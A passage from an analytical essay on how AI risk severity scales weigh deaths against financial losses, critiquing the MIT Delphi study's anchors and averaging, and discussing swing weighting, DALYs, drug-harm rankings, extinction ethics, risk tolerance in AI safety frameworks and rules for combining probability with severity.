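"Casualties" can include injured people, so the first rate may be more than $1 million per death. The rate falls so sharply within "severe" because that level covers a hundredfold range of losses and a ten-thousandfold range of deaths. It's hard to think of a moral view on which each death matters one-hundredth as much in a disaster that kills a million people as in one that kills a hundred.

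All three rates are far below the $14.2 million that the US Department of Transportation uses for one death avoided. At that value, a million deaths would be equivalent to a loss of $14.2 trillion, and a loss of $100 billion to about 7,000 deaths, near the lower end of "severe".

The low rate could change a ranking. Suppose one risk has a 20% chance of causing a $120 billion loss, and another has a 15% chance of killing 2 million people. The first ranks higher by chance of catastrophe. But the expected harms are $24 billion and 300,000 deaths, so anyone who values avoiding a death at more than $80,000 should rank the second higher. That includes even Ana, who would give up only $1 million to avoid a death.

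Saeri and colleagues don't present the anchors as exchange rates. They warn that anchors at the same level might not be equivalent, and suggest that "authoritarian lock-in", which the scale lists as a catastrophe, might belong with more than 100 million deaths instead of 1 million. The thresholds are also only minimums, so two catastrophes needn't be equally bad. The calculation therefore shows how the scale counts harms when every catastrophe is treated alike, as in the headline figures, and not what the researchers believe a life is worth.

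Other thresholds err in the opposite direction. The study compares its results with a question on the forecasting site Metaculus about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That pairing implies $200 million per death, 2,000 times the rate at the bottom of "catastrophic". OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which pairs thousands of deaths with hundreds of billions of dollars, implies about $100 million per death. The most likely explanation is that designers choose a very large number of deaths and a very large financial loss separately, then put the two side by side.

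Anchors that are harder to count also involve trade-offs. A privacy breach that affects slightly more than a million people is "severe", the same level as several hundred thousand deaths. Systemic discrimination and election interference can both count as "minor", while a company's loss of $2 million is "substantial". Readers can't convert these harms into a common unit, but they can still ask whether the relative ratings are reasonable.

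### The gap between $10 billion and $100 billion

The financial threshold for a catastrophe was originally $10 billion. Before the main survey, six experts tried out the scale while thinking aloud and found that figure too low compared with the other levels. Some AI-related risks already cause more damage than that in a year, and research on global catastrophes tends to start at $100 billion. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of "severe" at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion doesn't belong to any level. They acknowledge the gap and explain that they didn't want to burden the experts with a sixth level, but extending "severe" up to $100 billion would have closed the gap without adding a level.

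This change raised the implied value of a death from $10,000 to $100,000, although the objection in the pilot was to the size of a financial loss.

The experts' comments show that some of them had trouble with the financial anchors. One asked which level to choose for a loss between $10 billion and $100 billion. Others treated $20 billion a year as catastrophic, presumably because it adds up to $100 billion over five years. One of these wrote that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than that. On this reading, a catastrophe from cyberattacks is practically certain, yet the average estimate for weapons and cyberattacks was 21%. Other experts must have read the threshold differently, perhaps as a loss from a single event. If one expert in seven answered 100% and the rest answered 8%, the average would be about 21%, and it would describe nobody's opinion. (The study prints only three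 to five comments for each risk, so they can't show how common each reading was.)

The expert who asked about losses between $10 billion and $100 billion also pointed out that a million software engineers earning $100,000 each would lose $100 billion if they were out of work for a year. The scale would class this as a catastrophe, even if society as a whole were flourishing. It therefore puts the loss of a year's pay for a million people at the same level as a million deaths.

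The instructions made the financial anchor even more important. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the online version of the results, explains that experts who expected several types of harm were to use the highest level reached by any one type. Suppose an AI-assisted epidemic kills 50,000 people and costs $150 billion. The deaths alone would make it "severe", but the cost makes it "catastrophic", and it would still be "catastrophic" if it killed 900,000. Since $100 billion is a low threshold compared with a million deaths, the financial loss will often determine the level. A published chance of catastrophe doesn't show how much of that chance comes from deaths, financial losses or the collapse of democracy.

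This matters for the study's most quoted conclusion. MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, says that most established frameworks for governing risk would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable". That judgement is surely right for a 10% chance of a million deaths. But a 10% chance of losing $100 billion over the same period is an expected loss of $2 billion a year worldwide, and many governments might well tolerate that if AI brought large enough benefits. The summary may still be right about most of the 18 risks, but readers would need separate estimates for deaths and money to check.

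### What an average of levels hides

The study ranks risks by their average level. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* explains the calculation with an example. If a risk has a 20% chance of being negligible, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic, its expected severity is:

0.20 × 1 + 0.30 × 2 + 0.30 × 3 + 0.15 × 4 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.55

This formula uses the level numbers as severity weights, so every step up the scale counts the same. Raising the chance that a severe harm becomes a catastrophe by one percentage point adds 0.01 to the average. Lowering the chance that a negligible harm becomes a minor one by the same amount cancels that increase, although the first step might mean hundreds of thousands of extra deaths and the second a loss of a few thousand dollars.

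Few people would accept that trade, so it's worth trying weights that grow faster. Suppose each level counts ten times as much as the one below, which gives weights of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. The five risks with the highest averages under business as usual would then score as follows:

| Risk | Average level | Chance of catastrophe | Score with tenfold weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 2,280 to 2,690 |
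| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 2,240 to 2,650 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 1,890 to 2,270 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 1,980 to 2,380 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 1,530 to 1,920 |

The new scores are ranges because the average level and the chance of catastrophe limit the chances of the other four levels but don't determine them. For dangerous capabilities, catastrophe contributes 0.215 × 10,000 = 2,150. The remaining 78.5% of the probability must have an average level of about 3.08 to produce the overall average of 3.49. This remainder adds least to the score, about 130, if it is all on levels 3 and 4, and most, about 540, if it is all on levels 1 and 4. Saeri and colleagues have made the full distributions public, so anyone can apply the weights to them and replace each range with an exact score.

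The ranges are narrow enough to be useful. Dangerous capabilities and false information differ by only 1.5% on the original averages. With tenfold weights, dangerous capabilities score at least 19% and perhaps 76% higher than false information. Competitive dynamics, meaning a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, would probably drop from joint first to fourth. Some of these differences could be due to chance or to who answered, since different groups of experts rated each risk. The 95% confidence intervals for the chance of catastrophe overlap slightly, at 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities and 8.9% to 18.1% for false information.

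Tenfold weights are also a value judgement, though not an especially extreme one. The lowest death toll is 1 for "substantial", 100 for "severe" and just over a million for "catastrophic". If the weights followed those numbers, a catastrophe would count 10,000 times as much as a severe harm, and the ranking would almost exactly match the order of the risks by chance of catastrophe. Someone who cares more about common, moderate harms might prefer flatter weights and could defend them, but the study gives no argument for weights of 1 to 5.

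The average also makes safeguards look less useful than the experts expected. Pragmatic mitigations lowered the average level by only 0.36 to 0.53 points on the 1-to-5 scale, depending on the risk, but for competitive dynamics they cut the estimated chance of catastrophe by more than half, from about 17% to 7%.

MIT's *AI Priority Risk View*, an online dashboard, handles this better. It sorts risks by their catastrophe figures unless the user switches to the average level or the full distribution. However, it describes those figures as the percentage of experts who "chose Catastrophic", although no expert chose a single level. A figure of 21.5% is the average probability that experts gave to a catastrophe. It could mean that everyone thought one fairly unlikely, or that about a fifth were sure of one and the rest ruled it out. The experts disagreed most about the worst outcomes, so the spread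 of their answers is worth reading alongside the average.

### Harms without a column

None of the ten areas covers harm to animals or to AI systems themselves, which gives those harms a weight of zero. Saeri and colleagues did include the welfare of AI systems among their 24 risks, and told experts to adapt the column on human and civil rights for it. Many experts found this difficult, and some said their ratings reflected confusion about the question. The researchers left the result out of their main charts and warned against taking the low ratings to mean the risk is unimportant.

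Another problem is that the scale has a ceiling. One expert who commented on AI welfare thought the risk was almost certainly nothing, but saw a 0.0001% chance of suffering many orders of magnitude worse than all factory farming. Even with a weight of 10,000 on catastrophe, that chance adds only 0.01 to a score. Someone who shares this view would need a far higher top level. The ceiling also puts human extinction at the same level as a $100 billion loss. The probability of a catastrophe depends heavily on the threshold chosen for it. Forecasting tournaments that set theirs at 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

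Some human harms also fit the columns badly. When all 272 experts chose up to three risks that concerned them most, overreliance on AI ranked 8th, but it ranked 20th by average severity. The researchers suggest that the experts may have been reacting to well-publicised risks outside their own field, or that they cared about something the scale doesn't capture.

The second explanation is plausible. One expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of human judgement that would be very hard to reverse, and the scale has no column for that. Another mentioned suicides among people who use chatbots for emotional support. The scale covers the deaths but has no column for psychological harm short of death, although the researchers say they wanted a scale that could apply to it. Comparing the concern and severity answers only among experts who rated the severity of overreliance would help test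 the first explanation. If those experts also ranked it much higher by concern than by severity, the gap could not come from people outside the field.

### From sorting incidents to ranking risks

The researchers adapted their scale from two earlier ones. The first is the AI Harm Framework that Mia Hoffmann and Heather Frase published in 2023 for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. The second is a set of harm severity scales from 2024 by Simon Mylius, a co-author of the Delphi study. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies harms that AI has already caused, uses a closely related scale that takes its ten types of harm from CSET's work and adds "quantifiable criteria to support objective assessment".

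Setting the top of level 3 at both 99 casualties and a $100 million loss is a value judgement, because it treats the two losses as equally severe. The numbers still make the scale more objective in one sense, because two people who read the same report of 40 deaths will pick the same level.

This matters less when the aim is to sort incidents. If a database records an incident as level 3 for physical harm and level 2 for privacy, nobody has to decide whether the two columns are comparable. The Delphi study asked for one level across all ten columns, so its results depend on comparisons between them. The researchers say they used the best scale they could find. The problem seems to come from merging the columns more than from the columns themselves.

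### Writing a better scale

Most of these problems have fairly cheap fixes, which a designer could make in this order:

1. Say what the amounts refer to. The instructions should state whether a loss is the total over the period, the amount per year or the cost of the largest single event. They should also state whether to subtract gains and whether to count only harm that wouldn't have happened without AI. One expert in the Delphi study asked that last question about a kidney test that works worse for some groups of patients, since the alternative might be a test they couldn't afford.
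2. Ask about each kind of harm separately. An expert could spread 100 points over ranges of deaths and another 100 over ranges of financial loss. Ten areas would make the survey very long, so each expert could answer only for the two or three that matter most for a given risk.
3. Leave no gaps or overlaps between levels, and split the top level if it would otherwise put a large financial loss together with extinction.
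4. Choose exchange rates before writing anchors, if one combined level is unavoidable, and print them beside the scale.
5. Test pairs of anchors by asking people which is worse. If nearly everyone says that a million deaths are worse than a $100 billion loss, the two shouldn't share a threshold. Saeri and colleagues propose a separate Delphi study to agree on anchors. It would be useful even if the experts failed to agree, because it would show how far apart they are.
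6. Add a space for harms that fit no column, and read the answers before ranking anything.
7. Publish the full distribution for every risk, and state the weight on each level wherever an average appears.

With an exchange rate of $10 million per death, for example, a combined scale could look like this:

| Level | Deaths | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Under $10 million |
| 2 | 1 to 99 | $10 million to under $1 billion |
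| 3 | 100 to 9,999 | $1 billion to under $100 billion |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999,999 | $100 billion to under $10 trillion |
| 5 | 1 million or more | $10 trillion or more |

From level 2 upwards, each threshold is 100 times the one below, so anyone who averages the levels has a reason to use weights that also rise a hundredfold with each level. A $9 million loss is at the lowest level, which would seem absurd to a small firm that it bankrupts, and a $100 billion loss no longer counts as the worst kind of disaster. People who dislike these results can object to the $10 million figure directly, or replace it and recalculate the third column.

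## Setting the weights and deciding who sets them

Somebody has to choose the figure in a severity scale that treats one death as equal to a $10 million loss, and a score that covers ten kinds of harm requires at least nine such choices. Designers often make them by asking a panel to rate the importance of each harm from 0 to 100. The ratings are hard to use because a panel that rates deaths at 100 and financial losses at 40 hasn't said how many deaths it was comparing with how much money.

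### Why a weight needs a range

In a weighted sum, the designer usually divides each harm by the largest amount that the score covers and multiplies the result by a weight:

score = w₁ × (deaths / most deaths) + w₂ × (losses / largest loss)

A weight is therefore the number of points for going from no harm to the largest amount. Suppose going from 0 to 10,000 deaths adds 100 points and going from $0 to $50 billion in damage adds 40. One death then adds 100 / 10,000 = 0.01 points, and $1 billion in damage adds 40 / 50 = 0.8 points. One death adds as many points as $12.5 million in damage (0.01 / 0.8 = 0.0125 billion).

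As in the earlier index that rated harms from 0 to 10, changing a range changes the exchange rate. If the designer lowers the top of the first range to 1,000 deaths, perhaps because no system in the comparison could kill more, without changing the points, the value of a death rises from $12.5 million to $125 million. To keep the value at $12.5 million, the designer would have to cut the points for deaths from 100 to 10, which would look callous to anyone who reads a weight as a measure of importance.

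Professionals make this mistake too. Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that many analysts who don't know the mathematical theory set weights by importance alone. Asking people for direct ratings doesn't help much. *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight* found that such ratings change significantly less when the range changes than weights from methods that ask about the range explicitly.

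A manual for UK government analysts, *Multi-criteria analysis*, explains the point with a family choosing a toaster. Fred Jones cares most about even toasting. His daughter points out that every toaster on their short list toasts evenly, so the family gives the small remaining difference in evenness 15 points and the £12 difference in price 30. Similarly, a panel comparing AI systems that would all kill about the same number of people could reasonably give deaths fewer points than money, without valuing life any less.

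### Swing weighting

The usual remedy is swing weighting, in which people compare a swing from the bottom to the top of one range with a full swing on another. The steps below adapt the manual's procedure to an AI score with three kinds of harm.

1. Fix the ranges. Here they are 0 to 10,000 deaths, $0 to $50 billion in losses, and 0 to 500,000 people wrongly refused a benefit.
2. Ask the panel to imagine a year in which all three harms are at their worst, and to pick the one it would most want to bring down to zero. Suppose it picks deaths. That swing gets 100 points and becomes the standard.
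3. Take another harm and ask each member to write down, without discussion, how much its swing matters compared with the standard. Somebody who thinks it matters half as much writes 50.
4. Show everyone the spread of answers, ask the people with the highest and lowest to give their reasons, and hold a discussion.
5. Have a smaller group, usually the decision-maker or people who represent the decision-maker, settle the number. Suppose it settles on 40 for losses and 10 for wrongful refusals.
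6. Convert the points into exchange rates and read them back to the panel. These points value a death at $12.5 million and a wrongful refusal at $25,000, so 500 refusals count as much as one death. If the panel rejects any of those rates, return to step 3.

Panel members should write down their answers before discussing them, because otherwise the most senior or confident person may sway everyone else's. Reading the weights back as trade-offs also helps, because a member who readily agrees to "ten points" may well object on hearing that 500 families without their benefits count the same as one death.

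The facilitator should check two assumptions before anyone adds up the points. The first is that every death counts equally, so the facilitator should ask whether going from 0 to 5,000 deaths is as bad as going from 5,000 to 10,000. If the panel says no, the score needs a curve instead of a straight line. The second is that people can judge each harm without knowing the level of the others. The manual gives the example of a restaurant, where most people choose a main dish without looking at the wine list but may choose a wine to suit the dish. In an AI score, the second assumption would fail if the panel thought a $50 billion loss was much worse in a year when an epidemic had already exhausted public funds.

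### Borrowed and computed weights

A designer with no time for a panel can borrow weights, most conveniently from official monetary values. The US Department of Transportation puts the value of a statistical life at $14.2 million, based on what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death.

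Such a figure is public, has held up through years of argument inside government, and reflects the preferences of people who face the risk. But it also reflects how much money they have. Poor people can't pay as much for the same safety, so an agency that set a separate value for each income group would count their deaths for less. It can avoid this by using one figure for everybody. A harder problem is that the figure makes no sense for the largest disasters. Multiplied by 8.2 billion people, $14.2 million comes to about $116 quadrillion, roughly a thousand times the world's annual output. Nobody can give up a thousand years of income, so a rate that describes small risks can't be used to value extinction.

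Public-health researchers measure harm in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one lost year of healthy life. The Global Burden of Disease study, which compares the damage from diseases and injuries worldwide, multiplies the years people live with an illness by a disability weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then adds the years people lose by dying early. *Dealing with uncertainties in environmental burden of disease assessment* includes one set of weights with severe depression between 0.65 and 0.8 and low back pain between 0.05 and 0.1. If an AI companion app caused a year of severe depression in 1,000 people, at a weight of 0.7, they would lose 700 healthy years, the same as if 14 people each died 50 years early.

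DALYs would help with psychological harm, which the MIT and Queensland scale has no column for, but they can't cover fraud or lost votes. DALY weights also depend on whom researchers ask and how. According to *Quality-Adjusted and Disability-Adjusted Life Years (QALYs and DALYs)*, a panel of public-health experts set the original weights. In 1996, a small group of health professionals replaced them by comparing, for example, the value of extending healthy people's lives with that of extending the lives of people with a given condition. Critics attacked that method. For the 2010 version, IHME, the institute behind the study, used answers from thousands of people in several countries.

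In the same revision, the institute dropped two other value judgements after consulting philosophers, ethicists and economists. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* recounts that early versions of the study gave extra weight to years lived as a young adult, peaking at around age 25. Early versions also discounted future health. At the usual rate of 3% a year, a healthy year ten years from now counts 26% less than one today.

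Dropping age weights and discounting made the results simpler but not free of value judgements. Counting every year equally is a choice, and so is a discount rate of zero. A death that takes away 60 years of life still counts six times as much as one that takes away 10, which some older people might resent. *A scoping review of burden of disease studies estimating disability-adjusted life years* notes that the original researchers published estimates with and without age weights and discounting, because these reflect social preferences with no single correct answer. It would be better to publish AI risk scores this way too, with results under different value choices.

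Equal weights, the other common default, would value a death at $5 million with the ranges in the swing-weighting example.

Some designers compute weights from the data instead and describe them as objective. One popular method, entropy weighting, gives more weight to an indicator the more its values vary in proportion to their average. Suppose it has to compare three AI systems:

| System | Expected deaths | Expected losses |
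|---|---|---|
| X | 10,000 | $9 million |
| Y | 10,100 | $5 million |
| Z | 10,200 | $1 million |

Deaths vary by about 2% and losses ninefold, so the method gives losses more than 99.9% of the weight and ranks Z as the least harmful. This ranking trades 200 extra deaths for $8 million in savings, or $40,000 per death. Adding a fourth system could change the weights again. Statistics of this kind don't measure how much a death matters, but they are good for spotting two indicators that measure nearly the same thing, which helps a designer avoid double counting.

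### Ranking drugs by harm

Other fields put very different harms on one scale before AI scores did. In 2010 David Nutt, Leslie King and Lawrence Phillips published a ranking of drugs by the harm they do in the UK. A panel of experts used swing weighting on 16 criteria, nine for harm to users and seven for harm to other people. The panel gave harm to users 46% of the total weight and harm to others 54%. Alcohol ranked first, above many drugs that are illegal in the UK.

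In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson (2011) rejected the whole enterprise of ranking drugs by harm, partly because they questioned scientists' authority to set the weights. The panel gave deaths caused directly by a drug, such as overdoses, 80% of the weight of deaths related to it in other ways. Caulkins and colleagues call this a statement about value and not about numbers of deaths, and they see no reason to think that scientists' values match the electorate's. They slightly overstate the case, because a swing weight also depends on how far apart the drugs are on each criterion. Without those ranges, a reader can't tell whether the panel cared less about overdoses or the drugs only differed less in how many they cause.

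A more damaging objection is that the study measured harm to users per person but harm to others mostly as a national total. Tobacco and GHB, a party drug, both scored 37 for harm to users. Tobacco scored 17 for harm to others and GHB 2, which gave overall scores of 26 and 19. Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users, so if each user suffers the same harm, tobacco does 170 times as much harm to users in total. The overall scores reflect almost none of that difference. An AI score would have the same flaw if it added harm per user to total harm to bystanders, since a chatbot with 500 users could then score almost as high as one with 500 million. Changing the weights can't fix this, because the estimates have to be in matching units first.

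Caulkins and colleagues also doubt that a drug's harms can be added together. In their view, a substance that causes dependence and nothing else is no worse than water, and a deadly substance that nobody wants to take, such as arsenic, isn't a drug problem either. The trouble comes from drugs that are both harmful and hard to stop taking, and a sum can't represent that combination.

Caulkins and colleagues' last objection is to using the ranking to set policy, because a government chooses between policies rather than substances. Any cut-off between 27 and 54 on the panel's scale would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, from which anyone can easily make crack. They would replace the ranking with a table that has a column for each kind of harm and at least two rows for each drug, one for current law and one for the proposed change. A regulator could use the same layout to compare an AI system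 with and without a restriction.

According to Medical Xpress (2011), Nutt replied that the model is imperfect but "good enough to be useful". Every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to one point on a scale, so politicians are used to such estimates. That is a fair defence of having a total, but it doesn't justify the mixed units. Publishing the table along with the total would give both sides most of what they want.

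In Ohio State University's *US Drug Policy Does Not Align with Experts' Rankings of Drug Harms* (2026), 17 experts on drug use, three of them with lived experience, rated the harms of drugs in the United States. Four of the five drugs they rated least harmful were in Schedule I, the most restrictive legal category. The American panel rated every drug except cannabis as more harmful to users than to others, whereas harm to others was the main reason alcohol topped the British list. This difference may reflect the two countries' drug problems or the two panels' values, and comparing the drugs' overall ranks can't show which.

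### Extinction, future people and freedom

Swing weighting works best when people can picture both ends of the range. For some risks from advanced AI they can't, and the weights depend on long-standing disagreements in ethics. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everybody. He expected most people to think the difference between peace and the first war was greater. Parfit himself thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because extinction would also prevent the lives that might have followed.

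A simple formula separates the factual and moral parts of this question:

badness of extinction = people alive now + v × N

N is the number of people who would otherwise have been born later, and v is how much each of those lives counts compared with the death of someone alive today. N is an empirical estimate, though an extremely uncertain one, and v is a value judgement. Suppose humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years with 100 million births a year, so N is one trillion. The table compares extinction with a disaster that kills 820 million people, a tenth of the world's population, and has no effect on later births.

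| View | v | Yearly discount | Extinction compared with the disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 0 | None | 10 times as bad |
| Future people count fully, but discounted | 1 | 3% | 14 times |
| Future people count a little | 0.01 | None | 22 times |
| Future people count fully | 1 | None | 1,230 times |

These differences can change which risk people should work on. If one risk has a 0.1% chance of causing extinction and another has a 2% chance of causing the disaster, their expected harm is equal when extinction is 20 times as bad as the disaster. People who hold either of the first two views should work on the disaster risk, and people who hold either of the last two should work on the extinction risk. A v of just 0.82% is enough to reverse the order.

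Discounting at 3% a year makes the trillion future people count as much as about 3.3 billion living ones, and one death today count as much as 2.6 million deaths 500 years from now. Economists have good reasons to discount money, since people can invest it and later generations may be richer, but neither reason makes a later death less bad for the person who dies. Another reason for discounting is that humanity may not be around in 500 years, but that is a factual matter and belongs in the probability. If the chance of extinction from other causes were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 61% chance of lasting that long. Deaths 500 years from now would then count 61% as much as deaths today, compared with less than a millionth as much at the 3% rate. An analyst who lowers the probability to account for extinction from other causes and also discounts the deaths for it counts the same risk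 twice.

Political freedom is difficult to weight in another way, because people disagree about whether it should be traded off against other harms at all. A panel could compare 10,000 deaths with 10 million people living for ten years under a government they can't vote out. If the panel judged the two equally bad, one death would count as much as 10,000 person-years without political freedom.

A utilitarian, who judges outcomes by people's well-being, would try to calculate the rate. If living without political freedom makes a year of life 1% worse, 100 million such years add up to a loss of 1 million healthy years, the same as 20,000 deaths that each take away 50 years. The loss of freedom would then be twice as bad as the 10,000 deaths. Much of that calculation is empirical, and researchers could study how people's lives differ under free and unfree governments.

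Other views don't fit the formula. John Rawls gave basic liberties priority over economic gains, so no sum of money could make up for losing them. A very large weight on freedom only approximates that position, because a large enough financial loss would still outweigh a loss of freedom. A designer can represent the view more faithfully by setting a separate limit on the chance of losing political freedom and comparing money only among the options within that limit. Few people would take absolute priority literally, since it would forbid even a one-in-a-billion chance of losing any liberty, whatever it cost to avoid.

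### Who may decide

Subject experts usually set the weights, mostly because they are already involved in the assessment. A virologist can estimate how many people an epidemic would kill, but has no special authority to decide what sum of money should count as much as one of those deaths. The manual *Multi-criteria analysis* calls the choice of whose preferences count "ultimately political". It suggests aiming for the informed preferences of people as a whole, but admits that not everybody consulted will share that aim.

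AI developers know their systems best, which is a good reason to ask them for estimates but not to let them choose the weights. A developer earns the revenue from releasing a model but would bear only part of the damage from a disaster, so it has an incentive to underweight harm to outsiders.

A regulator can at least impose the same weights on every company, which makes their scores comparable. This works well for deaths and money, where official values exist. The case for letting an agency's staff decide how much political freedom is worth seems weaker. Elected legislators have a better claim to decide, but they rarely want to set a price for a life publicly. They also have little reason to care about foreigners or future people, who can't vote for them.

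Citizens' panels could help set the weights that legislators avoid. A randomly chosen group would hear evidence from people on several sides and then answer the swing questions. The results would be rough. With a panel of 100 people, the margin of error on a 60% majority is about ten percentage points, and whoever writes the briefing can influence the answers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) cites similar proposals to get public input on acceptable levels of risk, for instance through panels that represent several groups of stakeholders.

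The most defensible arrangement is probably for experts to estimate the harms, a citizens' panel to propose weights, and a regulator answerable to the legislature to adopt them or explain why not. The UK manual recommends carrying two or more sets of weights forward, because people who disagree about weights can sometimes still agree on what to do. A panel that can't agree therefore doesn't have to average its members' views into a compromise that none of them holds. A **weight profile** is a complete set of weights that expresses one coherent view of what matters. The four rows of the extinction table could each belong to a different profile.

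### How much risk to accept

People who agree on the weights can still disagree about whether a risk is acceptable. **Risk tolerance**, the level of risk a decision-maker is prepared to accept, is a separate value judgement. Two officials could agree on an AI system's expected death toll of 100 people a year and on how much weight to give each death, but disagree about whether to allow the system. One may think its medical benefits justify the risk, while the other objects that the people who might die never consented to it.

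Some industries state the risk they will tolerate as a number. In American aviation, according to Ziosi and colleagues, the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Between such limits, the common rule is to reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable. These numbers are clear only if their units are clear. For example, a fleet that flies 50 million hours a year at the aviation limit would expect one such failure every 20 years.

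AI companies mostly use capability thresholds instead, which trigger safeguards when a model can do something dangerous. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which quotes NVIDIA's formula, assessed 12 companies' safety policies. It found that none of the companies expresses its risk tolerance as a combination of severity and probability, or documents how it arrived at its tolerance. On the criteria for setting a tolerance, only Meta (22%), OpenAI (16%) and xAI (13%) scored above 10%. The assessment covers the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

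A few companies say what they want to prevent. xAI's threshold for misuse is more than 100 deaths, or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure. If the deaths and the damage are equally bad, this threshold implies a value of $10 million per death, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm implies about $100 million. Neither company says what probability of such an event it would accept. A developer could therefore release a model with a 1-in-20 chance of killing thousands of people, and outsiders could not show that it had exceeded its stated tolerance.

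The law may encourage this vagueness. California can fine a large AI developer up to $1 million for each violation of the developer's own framework, and a regulator can check a promise to keep the yearly chance of 100 deaths below 0.1% much more easily than a promise to avoid "severe" harm. Stelling and colleagues concede that detailed commitments may expose a company to legal liability, but they regard that exposure as part of the accountability the frameworks are supposed to provide. Requiring every developer to state a number would remove the advantage of staying vague.

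Some companies also measure their risk against their competitors'. The Anthropic policy in the assessment allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already released a similarly dangerous model without them, on the grounds that Anthropic would then add little to the risk. OpenAI's policy has a similar clause. This reasoning may be sound for a single release, but it doesn't limit the total risk across releases. If each new model may be 10% riskier than the riskiest one before it, ten successive releases can multiply the risk by 2.6.

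*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an expert meeting organised at Oxford, proposes sorting AI systems into categories by expected harm and fixing the safeguards required for each category in advance. In its illustration, an 85% chance of a fairly insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of the first and a 5% chance of the second might both be unacceptable. If all four judgements follow from a single limit on expected harm, the serious harm must count for between 17 and 95 times as much as the insignificant one (0.85 / 0.05 and 0.95 / 0.01). A table of tiers can therefore contain a severity weight as well as a tolerance, and a regulator that publishes such a table should state both.

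The memo says that the boundaries should depend on society's tolerance for risk, but that how society should choose them is undecided and companies choose them for now. Caputo and colleagues suggest starting with surveys of the people affected, or with estimates of the tolerance implied by people's past choices. They also point out that society bears the combined risk from all developers. If 12 developers each accept an independent 1% chance of catastrophe a year, the chance of at least one catastrophe that year is about 11%. To keep the total to 1%, society would have to limit each developer to about 0.08%. No developer can set that limit alone, because it depends on how many others there are.

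## Combining probability and severity

People who agree on every estimate and every weight can still rank risks differently if they combine probability and severity by different rules. Suppose a hospital group uses three AI systems, each with a known flaw. Over the coming year, the flaw in the scheduling system has a 95% chance of killing 10 patients, the one in the triage system has a 40% chance of killing 40, and the one in the drug-dosing system has a 2% chance of killing 100. The managers accept these figures and agree that every patient's death matters equally. They can afford to fix only one system this year.

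| Rule | Scheduling | Triage | Dosing | Fix first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm: probability × deaths | 9.5 | 16 | 2 | Triage |
| Weighted sum: half the probability (in %) plus half the deaths | 52.5 | 40 | 51 | Scheduling |
| Geometric mean, equal weights | 30.8 | 40 | 14.1 | Triage |
| Geometric mean, 80% of the weight on deaths | 15.7 | 40 | 45.7 | Dosing |
| Severity-first: keep flaws that would kill at least 50, then use expected harm | Out | Out | 2 | Dosing |
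| Probability-first: keep flaws with at least a 50% chance, then use expected harm | 9.5 | Out | Out | Scheduling |
| Worst case: deaths if it happens | 10 | 40 | 100 | Dosing |

More research on the three flaws wouldn't tell the managers which rule to use. The rules differ mainly in how far a low score on one part can offset a high score on the other:

- **Expected harm** lets them offset each other in exact proportion. A flaw that is half as likely and kills twice as many people scores the same.
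- A **weighted sum** lets them offset each other point for point. Here one percentage point of probability cancels one death, so a flaw that is certain to occur and kills nobody would score 50, which is more than the triage flaw. Sums make sense for adding up different harms within one outcome, but they are a poor way to join a harm to its probability.
- A **geometric mean** multiplies the parts after raising each to a power equal to its weight. With equal weights it always gives the same order as expected harm. With 80% of the weight on deaths, doubling the deaths makes up for a sixteenfold fall in probability. Nothing makes up for a zero.
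- **Severity-first screening** drops every risk below a severity threshold, however likely it is, and **probability-first screening** drops every risk below a probability threshold, however bad it is. Screening saves the cost of studying everything, but in this case both versions drop the triage flaw, which has the most expected deaths.
- A **worst-case rule** ignores probability, so a low probability offsets nothing. A one-in-a-billion chance of 101 deaths would come ahead of all three flaws.

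### Multiplying level numbers

Calculating expected harm requires actual probabilities and amounts of harm. Many assessors have only levels from 1 to 5, so they multiply the level numbers. A risk at probability level 2 and severity level 5 scores 10, and a risk at probability level 4 and severity level 3 scores 12. If those levels stand for a 1% chance of 1,000,000 deaths and a 30% chance of 100 deaths, the first risk has 10,000 expected deaths and the second has 30, even though the second scores higher.

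Like *SciHazard*'s hazard levels, the numbers indicate only rank order. If a designer numbered the top severity level 10 instead of 5, the million-death risk would score 20 and rank first.

Adding the level numbers can work better. Suppose each level stands for ten times the one below, with probabilities from 0.01% at level 1 to 100% at level 5 and death tolls from 10 to 100,000. Probability level 2 with severity level 5 means a 0.1% chance of 100,000 deaths, and probability level 4 with severity level 3 means a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths. Both give 100 expected deaths, and both pairs of levels add up to 7. Each step up a level multiplies the quantity by ten, so adding the level numbers has the same effect as multiplying the probability by the death toll. The result is still rough, because if each level covers a tenfold band, two risks with the same total can differ almost a hundredfold in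 expected deaths.

### Risk matrices

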